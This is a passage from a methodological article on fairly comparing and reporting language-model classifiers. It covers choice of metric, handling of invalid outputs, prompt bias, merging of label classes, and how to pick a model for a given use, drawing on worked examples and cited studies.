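> Our main metric is macro-F1 because all five labels matter equally for this task. Model B scored 0.703 and Model A scored 0.500 (95% interval for the difference 0.16 to 0.25). Model A never used "very negative" or "very positive" and gave all 70 reviews in those classes the adjacent, milder label. Model B labelled 48 of the 70 correctly, but it used those two labels 108 times and was wrong 60 times. Model A labelled 12 more reviews correctly overall, but that difference could be due to chance.

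By contrast, "Model A performs best" is true of accuracy on this test set, but it leaves out the metric, the possibility that the lead is due to chance, and the fact that A never uses two of the five labels.

### What must be equal between the models

A comparison is fair only if every model labels the same items from the same list of labels, and one rule covers all invalid replies. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Persian Sentiment Analysis* (Tohidi, Dashtipour and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with the same prompt on 900 social media posts, 300 in each of three classes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once answered "mixed", which was not an allowed label, and the researchers dropped that post from Claude's score only. This raised Claude's accuracy from 80.33% of 900 posts to 80.42% of 899. The ranking stayed the same, but with more invalid replies the same rule could have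 moved Claude past GPT-4o, which led with 80.67%.

Wang and Li kept only the texts for which all three of their models gave valid output. This compares the models on the same texts, but it can remove the hardest ones. A report that does this should also give each model's number of invalid outputs and a score that counts them as errors.

Repairing invalid replies can also change the per-class results. Zhang and colleagues moved any score outside the range from 0 to 5 to the nearest end. If a model answered 7, this rule would record a 5, and the model would seem to use 5 more often than it did. Such answers may have been rare or absent, since the prompt stated the range, but a report should still give the number of scores moved.

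A prompt developed on one model may favor that model, even when every model in the comparison receives the same prompt. Tai and Li rewrote the definition of one category after studying Gemma 4's errors. On new texts, the change raised Gemma's F1 for that category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's macro-F1 by 0.035. Researchers can avoid this by spending the same effort on a prompt for each model, using texts outside the test set, and then running every model with every prompt.

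Testing a model with several prompt wordings and label orders also shows whether it consistently neglects a class. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* reports that, when one prompt listed 28 emotions alphabetically, LLaDA answered yes to the first for 99.4% of comments. If only one order is tested, a preference for the first position would look like a preference for that emotion. A report should give the lowest and highest predicted share of each label across the prompt versions, because an average can hide that a model rarely predicts "very positive" in one order and predicts it too often in another.

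### When to merge intensity classes

Merging "very positive" with "positive" and "very negative" with "negative" makes sense when nobody will use the difference, or when human annotators can't agree on it. On the resulting three classes, A and B have identical confusion matrices, with an accuracy of 0.880 and a macro-F1 of 0.881. The five-class and three-class results together show that A and B recognise polarity equally well and differ only in how they judge intensity. The three-class result alone would suggest that the choice of model doesn't matter.

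Baral and colleagues recommend reporting three sets of scores for each new model on NEPSEE: three-class, five-point with lenient scoring, and five-point with strict scoring. Researchers should also state whether they got the three-class labels by merging the model's five-point answers or by asking the question again with three labels. Merging isolates errors of intensity, but asking again can change the polarity of some answers.

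Some uses require grouping the classes differently. Zhang and colleagues also scored the clock drawings as a screening test, in which a score of 3 or below counts as a sign of impairment. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 have similar average errors on the full scale, 0.67 and 0.75 points, but GPT-5 wrongly flags 19% of the 200 drawings with a true score of 4 or 5, while GPT-5.4 flags 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flags 72%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini do miss fewer of the drawings with a true score of 3 or below, 3% and 1% compared with GPT-5's 12%.

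GPT-5's most frequent error, giving a 4 to a drawing that should get a 5, has no effect on this test because both scores are above the cut-off. (The paper's discussion nevertheless lists that error as a source of false alarms.) A model can make many errors at the top of the scale and still suit the screening task, but you can see this only in the two-class results.

Researchers should decide which labels to merge before they see the results. Otherwise, they could try several groupings and keep the one in which their preferred model does best.

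### Choosing a metric and a model by use

A researcher who wants to know what fraction of reviews are very positive should compare each model's predicted share with the true share. The true share is 4%, while A's labels give 0% and B's give 6.3%. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that labelling errors can bias later analyses even when accuracy looks high.

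A random sample with human labels can correct the estimate. If people label $n$ texts, the corrected share of class $k$ is

$$\text{corrected share}=q_k+\frac{h_k-g_k}{n}$$

where $q_k$ is the model's predicted share in the whole collection, and $h_k$ and $g_k$ are the numbers of sampled texts to which people and the model give the label. Suppose people call 20 of 500 sampled reviews very positive and B calls 31 very positive. The correction is −2.2 percentage points, so B's 6.3% becomes 4.1%. For A, $q_k$ and $g_k$ are both zero, and the formula returns 20/500, the result of the human sample by itself. A label that a model never uses contributes nothing to the estimate.

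Wang and Li used a regression version of this correction to study questions such as how the share of hate speech differs between platforms. They also replaced each model's label with its probabilities for all the labels. This reduced the errors of the directly corrected estimates by 3.4% to 20.8% in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Probabilities might therefore make even a model like A useful for estimating the share of "very positive". Without human correction, probabilities did better than labels in only five of the nine combinations.

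When the goal is to find rare severe cases, the main figures are recall on the severe class and the number of flagged items someone has to read. B flags 45 reviews as very negative, including 20 of the 30 that actually are, while A flags none. All 30 are among the 225 reviews that A labels "negative", so a reader could still find them, but A's labels don't show which reviews to read first.

The number of true cases matters as much as the rate. ConfliBERT found 98 of the 154 hijackings in Meher's test set, and Confli-mBERT found 40. Meher suggests that researchers who study such events use ConfliBERT or check the labels by hand, while those who track trends in common events can use the model that is cheaper to build. That model suits trend studies only if its errors are unrelated to whatever the researcher compares, such as countries or years, so a report for this use should also give errors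 by country and year.

**Sending items to people.** When people check some of a model's labels, the useful figures are how many items they have to check and how many errors remain among the rest. If people check all 108 reviews that B labels as extreme, and always choose the right label, they correct 60 errors and raise the accuracy of the whole process from 0.798 to 0.858. The remaining errors include 22 extreme reviews with mild labels. If people instead check 108 of A's reviews at random, they correct about 21 errors, and accuracy rises from 0.810 to only 0.831. A could do better if it supplied probabilities, because people could then start with its least certain labels.

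### When to name several best models

Opitz advises authors to accept several winners if they can't make a strong case for one metric. Accepting several winners also makes sense when a single metric can't separate the models. Tohidi and colleagues compared each pair with McNemar's test, which uses only the texts that exactly one of the two models gets right. GPT-4o was right on 55 texts that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong, and the reverse happened on 45. Two equally accurate models would often produce a split at least that uneven (p = 0.37). No other pair differed significantly in sentiment accuracy either.

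Models that tie on accuracy can make different mistakes. Of the 300 negative texts, GPT-4o labelled about 20 positive, Claude 28 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 37. When GPT-4o misclassified a negative text, it more often labelled it neutral. Someone who mainly wants to avoid reversed polarity has a reason to prefer GPT-4o, although the difference needs to be tested separately.

Naming one winner may also affect which models other researchers notice. The two official winners of the SemEval-2017 tweet task tied, but Opitz found 555 citations for the system listed first and 271 for the other. System E, the most accurate of the top eight, had 23. Many things affect citation counts, and Opitz presents the link to rank only as speculation.

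### Long tables and favourable numbers

A table like the one for A and B can make the result hard to find, and it gives authors many figures to choose from. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, LLaDA-Instruct's best micro-F1 and best macro-F1 on toxic comments come from two different wordings of the question, so quoting them together describes a performance that neither wording achieved.

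Meher's comparison with prompted models also depends on the metric. Meher concludes from a sample of 2,000 events that no prompted model matches any fine-tuned one. This is true of accuracy, where Gemini 3 Flash scores 65.9% and Confli-mBERT 75.8%, but Gemini has the higher macro-F1, at 0.602 compared with 0.580. That lead may well be noise, because a sample with the same proportions as the full test set would contain only about eight hijackings, but the conclusion should still have been limited to accuracy.

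Authors can limit this freedom by choosing the main metric before any model labels the test set, along with its formula, the label scale, the rule for invalid replies and the size of difference that would count as a tie. Tai and Li similarly chose their two warning signs in advance and never used the test texts to decide which rules to revise. The headline result then comes from the main metric, and the other figures describe the errors behind it. Differences in single classes need more caution. Comparing five models in pairs on nine classes gives 90 differences, and about four or five would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance if the models were equally good.

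Choosing a metric in advance does not make it a good metric. Even if accuracy had been chosen in advance for the comparison of A and B, A would still have come first. The per-class rows would let a reader with a different use for the models reject that ranking, which is the main reason to print them even when they make the table long.

To keep the report short, the main result and a few sentences like those above can go in the text, the class figures in one table, and the full matrices in an appendix. With a hundred classes, the text can list the unused labels and the most frequent confusions, and a data file can hold the rest. That file should contain every model's label for every item. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which tracks what companies disclose about AI in their annual reports, gives precision, recall and support for its main labels. It could not give them for the finer labels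 that name AI vendors, because the saved validation output recorded only whether a passage mentioned a vendor at all.
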